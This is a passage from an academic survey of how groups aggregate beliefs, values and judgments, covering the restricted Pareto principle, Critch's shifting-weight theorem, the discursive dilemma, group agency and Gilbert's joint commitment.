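Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to options that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, so it covers a coin toss but not the duel. They prove that a group satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities. Further conditions like Harsanyi's make the weights positive. Surprisingly, the principle determines the group's beliefs as well as its utilities, even though it applies only where members agree about the facts.

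The obvious drawback of the restricted principle is that the group will sometimes overrule all its members. Their agreement can also still mislead the group. Mongin and Pivato give an example, adapted here to a broken pipe. The fault is in the north section with a probability of 49 per cent, in the middle with 2 per cent and in the south with 49 per cent. One engineer privately rules out the south, and another the north. Each is now 96 per cent sure that the fault is at one of the two ends, so both prefer a repair that works only there. Because they agree on the probability that the repair will work, the group should go ahead under the restricted principle. But if the engineers combined what they know, they would see that the fault is in the middle, where the repair won't work.

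Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a similar case about Brexit. Everyone in a group believes that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy, so they all prefer to stay. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and are reliable. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied there would be harm and are wrong. The members therefore agree about the economy for conflicting reasons.

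Averaging beliefs also causes problems when new information arrives. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, so his utility for losing is 0. He may also have a superior weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
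| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With averaged utilities, the group assigns 0.5 to a win for the first man and −2 to a win for the second, so it rejects the duel, which has an expected utility of −0.75. Then everyone learns that the second man does not have a better weapon. The group's decision now depends on whether it averages the two men's probabilities before or after updating on this news. If it averages first, the probability that the first man is stronger rises to 0.83 and the duel is worth about 0.08, so the group accepts it. If both men update first, the average probability is only 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19, so the group still rejects it.

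Dietrich's solution averages utilities in the ordinary way but uses geometric averages for beliefs. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The order then makes no difference, and the duel is worth about 0.01 after the news. Dietrich proves that, with three or more possibilities, only rules of this type update consistently, respond smoothly to changes in members' preferences, and respect unanimous indifference when members' beliefs are identical. The group then has to respect even fewer agreements than under the restricted principle, because it need not defer to its members at all when their beliefs differ at all.

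It isn't obvious that one principle should settle both what a group believes and what it values. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that beliefs are a question of evidence and values a question of ethics. They restrict the Pareto principle to events whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs almost agree on. For instance, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature may still all put the chance that its sixth decimal digit is a 7 at almost exactly one in ten. The restricted principle still implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it leaves the group's beliefs open. I find this the most convincing of the restrictions, because it lets a group defer to the best-informed member about the pipe without giving that member's wishes any extra weight.

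Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. People may disagree about probabilities, but their unanimous preference counts only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. An exchange of apples for pears between people with different tastes passes this test. The duel fails because no probability of the first man's winning is both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

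### Relaxing the group's rationality

Mongin and Pivato report that giving up expected utility theory alone doesn't much help a group keep the whole Pareto principle. The impossibility remains even if the group only has to respect state dominance.

A more radical change is to let the group have a range of probabilities and reserve judgment when they lead to conflicting conclusions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* describes such a result by Danan and colleagues, in which the members have ranges too. The group can give weight to all its members only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. If some probability were plausible to both gentlemen in the duel, at least one of them would no longer be sure that fighting was better, so the agreement that creates the problem would disappear.

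Members who reserve judgment can also agree for conflicting reasons. In an example from the same paper, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform that gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both think that the first state could have any probability from 20 to 80 per cent. Neither is willing to call the status quo at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the probability were 80 per cent, and Bob if it were 20. A group that respected their shared reluctance couldn't choose by adding up their utilities with equal weight, because the reform's total utility is −40 in both states.

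Ranges also treat every probability inside them as equally plausible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets members and the group regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, and allows their preferences to be intransitive as well as incomplete. The group must still ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible, so even slight differences in members' best guesses cause the problem. Weakening the rationality requirements this much therefore helps little, and the group may still have to choose between options it can't rank.

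### Critch's shifting weights

A group can respect every unanimous preference, including spurious ones, by adding up the expected utilities that its members calculate from their own probabilities. The residents' weather plan scored 16.5 this way. This amounts to giving each member a different weight in each state of the world. Ana's weight is 0.8 if the winter is dry and 0.2 if it is wet, while Chloe's is 0.2 if it is dry and 0.8 if it is wet.

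*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what this means for decisions over time. It considers two parties, such as two nations, who build a machine to act for both, but the mathematics applies equally to a company or a treaty. Before the machine starts, the parties choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own expectations.

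Critch proved that a policy is efficient exactly when, for some pair of starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, each action maximises:

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to what the machine has observed so far, given its past actions. *E*₁ is the first party's expected utility from the action, calculated with their own updated beliefs. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for the second party. So a party whose beliefs predicted the observations better gains weight. If both parties have the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal, so the ratio between the weights never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum.

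Critch illustrates this with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

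No fixed weights can produce this bet. If Alice has less than a third of the weight, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If she has between one-third and two-thirds, they split it, and if she has more, she gets it all. At the boundaries two options tie, but however the tie is broken, one person can expect at most 20. If the weights instead start equal and shift, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her all of it then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it. If a second cake also looks red, and both had made the same predictions about it independently of the first, the ratio grows to 81 to one.

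The bet has the same structure as the duel. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30, whereas splitting the cake would give them 40. They both prefer the bet only if each thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning, so no shared belief could justify it. Critch's theorem shows how a group can respect such agreements, but not whether it should. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler would say that the group need not respect this one.

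The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls this assumption critical, because people often change their minds when they learn what others think. It also notes that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights, since a policy that serves only Alice is also efficient. Critch adds that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

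### Can the group's values stay fixed?

Someone who watched the robot give Alice the red cake might conclude that the pair cared only about her. Had the cake looked green, the observer would have concluded that they cared only about Bob, even though neither person's tastes would have been different. By the next decision, Alice and Bob may have the same beliefs about everything that still matters, but the robot will still favour whoever predicted the last colour.

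Alice and Bob's current desires and beliefs then don't fully determine the pair's values. The weak claim that group values depend on members' attitudes holds only if it also covers earlier attitudes, as with a group that keeps count of past coin tosses. Alice and Bob's initial agreement stays fixed, with its original weights and beliefs, but the pair's ranking of outcomes can change.

A group can keep one ranking of outcomes if it treats disagreements about facts as something to resolve with evidence. It must then be willing to reject a duel or a bet that all its members want. This seems right for a family or a court, where a poor forecast is no reason for someone's interests to count less. But two rival nations sharing a machine may have no common purpose beyond the terms they negotiated, and each may refuse to join unless it can bet on its own predictions.

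## Can a group accept what every member rejects?

Three people own the company they work for. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them could bear the loss, and wrong otherwise. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, has them judge as follows:

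| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but if the company adopts the majority view in every column, it accepts three claims that together require the sacrifice and still refuses to make it.

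### Voting on the reasons or on the result

The employees could discuss the matter and vote directly on the sacrifice, which they would reject by three votes to none. Or a chairperson could ask for a show of hands on each of the three conditions and work out the answer from the results. Every condition would pass by two votes to one, so the company would give up the pay rise even though all three employees oppose the sacrifice. Pettit calls the first method conclusion-centred and the second premise-centred.

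The employees oppose the sacrifice for conflicting reasons, like the two gentlemen in the previous section who wanted a duel. The first thinks the danger is real but the guard is useless, while the second thinks the guard works but there is little to guard against. Their unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence against the sacrifice than it looks. The majority for each condition can also be much larger. If ten employees considered ten conditions and each rejected a different one, every condition would pass nine to one, but all ten employees would still vote against the sacrifice.

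Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group whose members reason together about connected questions. The pattern can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose a court must order a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

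Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each employee judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of everything else. If all three conditions hold, a premise-centred vote approves the sacrifice 48 per cent of the time and a conclusion-centred vote only 27 per cent. If exactly one condition fails, the premise-centred vote wrongly approves it 13 per cent of the time and the conclusion-centred vote 6 per cent. The company's choice of method should therefore depend partly on whether wasting a pay rise would be worse than leaving a dangerous machine unguarded.

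### Staying consistent over time

Most groups don't vote on all their reasons at one meeting, and members often support the same decision on different grounds. Pettit argues that these groups still face the dilemma, because earlier decisions limit later ones. In his example, a political party decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else.

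| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Second member | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three members has a budget that adds up, but the majority's budget doesn't. If the party lets the September vote stand, Pettit says, it will become a laughing-stock. It could instead revoke an earlier decision, but a party that did this every time would be no more credible. So it must often let its past decisions settle the new question, whatever its members now think.

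The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes, even though the members' opinions stay the same. If the party votes on taxes and defence first, it has to cut other spending, as the first member wants. If it votes on defence and other spending first, it has to raise taxes, as the third member wants. If it votes on taxes and other spending first, it has to cut defence, as the second member wants.

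### List and Pettit's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a large class of other rules have the same problem. They consider rules that turn members' yes-or-no judgments into judgments for the group, and they set three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member is rational.
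- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

To be rational in the theorem's sense, a member must accept either each proposition on the agenda or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). They must also accept any agenda proposition that follows from others they accept (deductive closure). The theorem applies to any group of two or more whose agenda includes two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No aggregation rule that meets the theorem's three conditions always gives such a group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

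A court with three judges shows why. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't breach it, another thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract was invalid, and the third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. So two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two deny that both claims are true. Anonymity requires the court's judgment on a claim to depend only on how many judges accept it, and systematicity requires the same number to have the same effect on every claim. Since two judges accept each of these three claims, the court has to accept all three or none.

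Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court accepts none, it doesn't deny that there were both a contract and a breach, so completeness requires it to affirm that there were both. It must then also accept that there was a contract, which it has declined to do.

For a larger odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. The three counts stay equal, so the argument still works. For an even number, we can choose opinions so that exactly half the judges think there was both a contract and a breach. That claim and its denial then have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

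The proof doesn't depend on where a rule sets its threshold, so requiring two-thirds support doesn't help. It also doesn't depend on what the propositions are about. They could include "safety matters more than pay", so the theorem covers a group's judgments about values as well as facts. Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition, but it also requires the group to treat all issues alike. In a 2004 companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit compare their theorem with established results about preferences.

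### How groups escape

Real groups do reach consistent judgments, and List and Pettit describe what they give up to do so. In some groups, the members' disagreements follow a pattern. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle about everything, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's. The three employees can't form such a line, because each is the only one to reject some condition and would have to stand at one of the two ends. Discussion may sometimes bring a group closer to this pattern.

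Other groups give up anonymity by letting a director or a chairperson resolve contradictions, often subject to appeal. A group can also give up completeness by accepting only what nearly everyone accepts. If the group votes on *k* propositions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes for each one guarantees consistency. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects each accepted proposition, so all the dissenters together can't make up the whole group. At least one member accepts everything the group accepts, and because that member is consistent, so is the group. The employees vote on four propositions, so each would need more than three-quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. The company would reject the sacrifice and have no view about the danger, the guard or the cost. List and Pettit think most groups that worked like this couldn't get anything done.

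The premise-centred method gives up systematicity, since the group votes on some propositions and deduces the rest. List and Pettit regard this as a good solution wherever members agree on which propositions to treat as premises. In a court, the law usually settles that. Elsewhere, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The employees could treat their unanimous opposition to the sacrifice as fixed and infer that at least one of the conditions must fail, but they would still have to decide which.

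A group could also put up with contradictions, or refuse to draw out the consequences of its judgments. List and Pettit reject both options because such judgments would do little to guide action.

### Dependence across many issues

A rational group's judgment on one question therefore can't in general depend only on its members' judgments on that question, as List and Pettit concluded in their 2006 paper on supervenience. Suppose the first employee comes to think that the guard would work but that the danger isn't serious. She still opposes the sacrifice, and so do her colleagues. But now only one of the three employees thinks the danger is serious, so a premise-centred company drops the plan, even though no employee's view of the sacrifice has changed.

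Issue-by-issue supervenience fails here. But holistic supervenience still holds, which means that the members' judgments on all the issues, together with the procedure they follow, determine the group's judgment. For the employees, nine judgments about the conditions and the rule for combining them determine the result. With the same nine judgments and a conclusion-centred rule, they would have kept their pay rise.

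Pettit insists that there is "no ontological mystery" here. If we copied everything about the members and their relations, including their judgments and their willingness to follow a procedure, we would also copy every judgment and intention of the group. The copy would have to include the party's record of earlier votes, since the members' present opinions don't determine its September decision. But that record consists of things that members did and still accept as binding, and it doesn't add another mind to theirs.

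### From a procedure to a mind

Pettit nevertheless concludes that some groups have minds of their own. A group with a purpose must keep its judgments and intentions consistent over time, or its actions will work against one another and neither members nor outsiders will take it seriously. As the party's budget shows, consistent members can still form an inconsistent group, so the group must also check its own judgments for consistency. Pettit argues that a group that does this behaves like an agent, and that there is no good reason to treat this as mere appearance. An agent doesn't need to be made of anything inherently mental, since brain cells aren't inherently mental.

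One might object that this counts the same people twice, first as three employees and then as a company. Pettit replies that the company can't exist without members but can hold judgments and intentions that conflict with theirs. When the chairperson announces that the company will forgo the pay rise, no employee yet intends to bring this about. The employees form that intention afterwards, because of the company's decision.

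Pettit goes further and calls these groups persons, because others can hold them to what they have said. An opinion poll may find that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending on everything. Nobody can fairly reproach the public for this inconsistency, since every citizen may have a consistent view and the public has no way to correct itself. A political party that published the same programme would have to justify it or change it. He admits that such persons have no perceptions, feelings or degrees of belief, and describes them as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". Pettit (2023) still counts states among group agents.

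If Pettit is right about the company, Quinton's summative view is wrong even in its weakest form, which requires at least one member to share the group's belief. But Quinton's defenders can accept the voting table and still deny that the company believes anything. On their account, three people who oppose a plan have carried it out because they had agreed to abide by a procedure. The voting results fit both descriptions, so the dispute is over whether behaving consistently for a purpose is enough to make something an agent.

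The answer also depends on what "irreducible" means. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) says that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls the book's core argument for this invalid. The argument observes that group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition often depends on members' attitudes to others. It then infers that we can't predict facts about the group from facts about its members. The employees are a clear counterexample. The company's decision fits both observations, but anyone with the table and the rule can predict it by counting votes.

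### Flanagan's argument from testimony

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), the legal philosopher Brian Flanagan accepts the mathematics and takes it to show that the group intentions people talk about can't all be both fully rational and determined by a rule from members' attitudes. List and Pettit keep full rationality and so conclude that some group intentions don't follow from such a rule, but Flanagan thinks they should have given up full rationality instead.

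His reason concerns how we find out what a group intends. We learn what a person intends mostly because they tell us, without our needing to know anything about their brain. A prime minister's spokesman can tell us too, because the prime minister has told him. But a group can't tell its spokesman anything, because only individuals speak. If we trace the spokesman's statement back, we arrive at members' votes, which reveal the group's intention only if we also know the rule for which combinations of votes are sufficient. Every group intention that we can identify therefore follows from such a rule.

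Flanagan supports this by pointing out that lawyers say a court reached a decision whenever most judges voted for it, even if the judges' published reasons show that a majority rejected each ground for it. In a 1949 United States Supreme Court case, Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". People still called the result the court's decision. They would be more reluctant to say that a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Flanagan concludes that we expect groups to meet only a minimal standard, such as having no cyclical preferences, and don't require their intentions to fit their beliefs.

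List and Pettit describe a procedure that might avoid this choice. The group takes a provisional vote on each issue, and if the results conflict, it considers the possible revisions and votes on which to make. This lets the group reflect on each conflict instead of applying a priority fixed in advance. Flanagan answers that the example they describe is itself a rule and that courts don't use it. He adds that a majority vote among three or more revisions may produce a cycle. The procedure might not settle the employees' case either, since each employee would probably want the company to give up the condition they personally reject, and each of the three revisions would get one vote.

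Flanagan's argument is strongest for courts and legislatures, whose decisions have legal force only because they follow from a known rule. It is weaker for a firm that has repeatedly closed unsafe factories. Outsiders can reasonably infer that the firm prioritises safety without knowing how its board votes, much as they infer an animal's aims from its behaviour. Flanagan doubts that a group's conduct can be separated from its members' conduct. But his argument is mainly about what we can identify, and he accepts that it undermines the case for irreducible group intentions without refuting it.

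### Rovane's objection

Other critics think Pettit doesn't take group minds seriously enough. Pettit holds that when someone's own views conflict with those of a group they act for, the human being has priority. An employee named Jones, for example, decides whether to set his own preferences aside and act for the company. Pettit's reasons are that people control whether they join and leave most groups, that others praise or blame Jones himself for doing his part, and that we can't make sense of two persons competing inside one head. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Carol Rovane, who gives natural and institutional persons roughly equal standing.

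Rovane replies that the position is unstable. If a group becomes an agent by achieving rational unity, then rational unity is what makes an agent, and the unity within one human life isn't special. On her view, unity always takes effort and will, and people can achieve it within a group, a whole human life or part of one. Achieving it in a group usually prevents each member from achieving it across their whole life, because some of the thoughts in a member's head then belong to the group's point of view. For instance, the first employee believes the guard is useless when she thinks for herself, but reasons from the premise that it works when she acts for the company.

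This example doesn't seem to require two agents. People often reason from premises they don't believe, as a lawyer does for a client. The employee may do so because she values following a fair procedure. She can then be a single rational agent who privately doubts the guard but helps to install it. Still, Rovane has found a gap in Pettit's account. Pettit's test for agency considers only how something behaves, so it gives human beings no priority over groups. He has to base this priority on further facts about who controls whom, and those facts vary, since an employee can resign from a company more easily than a citizen can leave a state.

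### Inside an accounting board

Philosophers on both sides mostly rely on invented committees. *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley 2021) compares List and Pettit's conditions with the workings of a real committee, the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules govern company accounts in more than a hundred countries. The paper draws on interviews held between 2009 and 2016 with 21 people, fourteen of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. It reports failures of all three conditions in the theorem, and of the requirement that the group's own judgments be rational.

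Two men chose the first fourteen board members, picking people who were "by and large of like mind", so not every combination of opinions was possible. The members didn't have equal influence either. A forceful group that favoured valuing assets at current market prices came to dominate discussions, partly because many of its opponents were not native English speakers. Some members also shaped the proposals the board would vote on by meeting the technical staff outside official channels, writing text for them to insert word for word, or helping to hire staff who shared their views.

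The board also contradicted itself. It withdrew a draft standard after critics noticed that the draft's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's conceptual framework, but it left in force another standard with almost the same definition.

The predecessor body's behaviour in the 1990s was even less systematic. In 1995, an international organisation of stock market regulators gave it three years to produce a set of core standards. If it failed, it would lose the regulators' endorsement and probably its authority. For one of the missing standards, on financial instruments, the body copied an American standard almost verbatim and approved it after very little discussion of the details. Members may have had firm views about those details, but they voted for the whole package because they wanted the body to survive. The later board also made trades between standards, holding one back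 to improve another's chances even when the two had little in common.

These findings are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to rules that meet certain conditions. List and Pettit themselves say that groups stay rational by violating at least one of those conditions. But the findings count against inferring from a failure of systematicity that there is a group agent we can't explain through its members. The board's decisions didn't depend issue by issue on what members thought of the accounting, but ambition, fear of irrelevance, bargaining and fluency in English explain them well, and these are all facts about individuals. Alexander and Morley conclude that a failure of systematicity is compatible with both reducible and irreducible groups, and that anyone who believes in irreducible group agents now has to produce an example. The evidence comes from a single board, and the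 researchers found interviewees partly through other interviewees' recommendations, but one good case is enough to show that the inference is unreliable.

### List and Pettit's replies

List and Pettit anticipated parts of this in *Group Agency*, which Alexander and Morley quote at length. List and Pettit expect disagreement even among experts with no conflicts of interest, so a group can't rely on its members to think alike. The accounting board supports this view, since its hand-picked members split into two camps that called each other "space cadets" and "dinosaurs". List and Pettit also hold that a group can't tolerate inconsistency if it is to act as an agent. The evidence for this is mixed, because the board withdrew one standard when critics pointed out a contradiction but kept using another that had the same fault.

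Their reply on reducibility is more modest than the phrase "minds of their own" suggests. They call the autonomy of group agents "epistemological rather than ontological in character". In their view, groups consist entirely of organised individuals, but we have little chance of understanding or influencing a group agent if we look only at what each individual is doing. Pettit compares this with explaining a person's behaviour by their beliefs rather than by the activity of their neurons.

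Alexander and Morley see two ways to read this. If it means that tracing a group's decisions back to its members is hard, it is true but, in their view, not very interesting. If it means that no individual-level explanation is possible even in principle, List and Pettit haven't shown it, and the interviews provide several such explanations. The theorem does seem to support only the first reading, but that reading matters more than Alexander and Morley allow. They needed years to get access to a single board. A customer in dispute with a large company usually has to work from its stated policies and past conduct, because the customer can't get the individual-level explanation.

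### A more complex aggregate

List hesitates to call the result of a premise-centred vote an aggregate attitude, because he uses the term narrowly, to require issue-by-issue supervenience. He suggests seeing the result as a correction of the members' aggregate attitudes, or as an attitude the group might adopt if it were an agent in its own right. But the premise-centred method is still an aggregation rule, since it takes nine judgments about the conditions and returns an answer about the sacrifice. The discursive dilemma therefore refutes the strong claim that a group's attitudes are a simple function applied issue by issue, at least for groups that make consistent yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, but it does not refute the weak claim.

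The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments, which limits what it tells us about weighted sums. Suppose each employee gives a probability of 90 per cent to the two conditions they accept and 10 per cent to the one they reject, and treats the three as independent. Each then gives about an 8 per cent probability to all three conditions holding. If the company averages these probabilities, it gives each condition 63 per cent and the combination 8 per cent. These probabilities are consistent, because three claims can each be likely even when they are unlikely to all be true together. Averaging consistent probabilities always gives a consistent result, even though each issue is averaged separately. The dilemma returns only when the company has to turn its probabilities into public statements, and says "yes" to each condition at 63 per cent and "no" to the sacrifice at 8 per cent.

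Courts, parties and companies do have to make such statements, because others rely on them. For these groups the aggregate has to be complex and may need information that isn't in the members' judgments. The party's programme depends on the order of the votes. The accounting board's standards depended on who drafted the text, who spoke most forcefully and what outside regulators would accept. A function that includes all of this still describes how individuals produce the group's position. But someone who knew only each board member's view on every accounting question would often have predicted the wrong standard.

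## Do people create shared values by committing or deliberating together?

An aggregation rule needs members who already have values or judgments of their own. Some philosophers think a group can acquire a value more directly, when its members jointly commit to it, even if none of them holds that value privately. Other writers expect discussion to change members' values, and therefore what an aggregation rule would combine afterwards.

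Margaret Gilbert is the main defender of the idea that people create shared values by committing together. *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) mentions the old question of whether groups are simply aggregates of individuals. In her own theory, a "joint commitment" binds the members of a group together.

### How a joint commitment forms

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with a decision that someone makes alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she criticises herself for acting against a decision that still stood, even if she made it on a whim. But because she made the decision alone, she can drop it alone by changing her mind.

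A joint commitment binds two or more people at once. In the basic case, it forms in three steps:

- Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others.
- Everyone knows that everyone has done so, and knows that the others know it.
- The commitment then applies to all of them, and only all of them together can cancel it, unless they have some other understanding.

If Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes, that is enough to create a joint commitment. A joint commitment can also give one person the power to make further commitments for the group. If Jane tells her husband to decide where they go and he accepts, his choice commits them both.

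People can jointly commit to a plan, a belief or a value "as a body", which Gilbert explains as speaking and acting so that together they imitate a single person who holds it. Suppose Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, she mustn't look amazed or say something disparaging, whatever she privately thinks of his chances.

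Each party can demand that the others keep to the commitment, and rebuke them if they don't. If Anna and Marco have committed themselves to wait for Roberta, and Marco starts to leave, Anna has the standing to order him back, but a passer-by doesn't. Gilbert distinguishes having this standing from being right to use it. In her sense, two thieves can owe it to each other to go through with a robbery, even though neither of them should.

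Gilbert applied this to values in a 2005 paper. She holds that having a value means believing that something has a certain worth, and that a group has a value if its members are jointly committed to believing this as a body.

### Values that nobody holds

Suppose the three residents openly agree to stand for the view that green space matters more than parking, and Chloe later changes her mind without telling anyone. If a shared value is an attitude that all the members hold and know they share, the residents have lost it. On Gilbert's account, they still have it and will keep it until all three agree to give it up. If Chloe starts to campaign for a car park, Ana and Ben can accuse her of breaking her commitment to them, not just of being wrong.

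The residents could also have a common attitude without a joint commitment. They might all have liked green space for years and known this about one another, but never expressed readiness to stand for it together. Chloe could then change her mind without owing the others an explanation.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives a more extreme case. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee, so that they will have to turn back. Gilbert thinks that getting to the bank is still their collective goal, although neither wants to get there. Nobody could work out this goal by combining what the two currently want, because it depends on their earlier agreement, just as the political party's budget depends on its past votes.

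A joint commitment resembles a voting rule that requires unanimity both to adopt a value and to repeal it, except that members express readiness to be bound by the value rather than a preference for it. Someone may agree to uphold a value out of politeness, or because joining the group requires it.

Such values can be hard to change. As the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen (2017) explains, Gilbert thinks collective beliefs can slow down science, because researchers who express contrary views risk rebuke or even ostracism. A group could similarly uphold a value long after most of its members had stopped believing in it. If those members all keep quiet, they may not discover that others have stopped believing in it too, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

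### De Vecchi's objection

De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, argues that Gilbert's account makes values too incidental to what unites a group. Gilbert says that a group doesn't need shared values, since its members could jointly commit to a rule or a plan instead. In her view, shared values unite people only through a joint commitment to those values, and a joint commitment to anything else would unite them in the same way.

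De Vecchi prefers the approach of the German philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that we grasp values by feeling them, not by forming beliefs about them. Scheler also ranked values partly by whether people have to divide them up. For example, a bigger slice of cake for one person leaves less for the rest, but any number of people can enjoy the same view. De Vecchi concludes that the less divisible a value is, the more easily people can share it. She adds that some values, such as solidarity, are collective by nature and help keep a group together.

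Gilbert could accept much of this. A group committed to solidarity may well last longer than one committed to admiring Joe, but she is asking what makes a value the group's own, not which values best hold groups together.

The point about feeling is harder for her to answer. Betty can say all the right things about Joe without admiring him. If every member of a group were like Betty, we could say the group professed the value, but it is doubtful that anyone in it would be valuing anything. The same doubt applies to List and Pettit's group agents, which have no feelings either.

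### Is joint commitment superfluous?

Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject". Critics have worried that this adds a mysterious extra subject to the individuals. She replies that the phrase is only a label for the people involved, and that she isn't proposing a new centre of consciousness. She accepts Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more entities than we need, but she thinks we need joint commitments because personal beliefs and intentions don't explain why Anna can give Marco orders. Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, argues that "we" refers to several people, and that the sense of intimacy it can convey doesn't come from joint commitments.

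In a review of Gilbert's book *Joint Commitment*, Seumas Miller questions whether her three steps produce a commitment at all. Someone who says they are ready to commit themselves to something hasn't yet done so, and it is unclear why two such statements should bind two people. Where people do have obligations to each other, Miller thinks an ordinary agreement is the obvious source, and joint commitment "looks to be superfluous".

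He also describes a joint action that involves no commitment. John and Mary are strangers locked in adjacent hotel rooms, with no way to communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert their keys within five minutes. Both want chocolate, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They will surely insert their keys, although neither has expressed any readiness to do so or owes the other anything.

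Gilbert replies that an agreement is itself a joint commitment. It gives the parties rights against each other even if what they agreed to do was foolish or wrong, so these rights don't seem to come from morality. The dispute is therefore about whether agreements explain joint commitments or the reverse. This makes little difference to the residents' stand on green space, because either way they are bound by an earlier act rather than by their current opinions.

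The chocolate machine example shows that people can act together without committing themselves first. But John and Mary may not share a value, since each just wants some chocolate.

### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a theory of how people can act as a group without an agreement. Its standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Ana and Ben each choose High or Low without communicating, and both know the payoffs:

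| | Ben chooses High | Ben chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses High | 2 each | 0 each |
| Ana chooses Low | 0 each | 1 each |

If Ana asks "What should I do?", the answer depends on Ben, even though it seems obvious that both should choose High. High is better for her if she thinks the chance that he will choose it is above one-third, and Low is better if she thinks it is below. Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects from Ana, so neither can work out what the other will do without knowing what the other expects. If both expect Low, both will choose Low, and neither could gain by switching alone.

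Ana and Ben would still have this problem if they were unselfish. If each wanted to maximise their combined payoff, every number in the table would double, but each would still have to guess what the other would do. So two people can share the goal of maximising the sum of their payoffs and still not know how to act on it.

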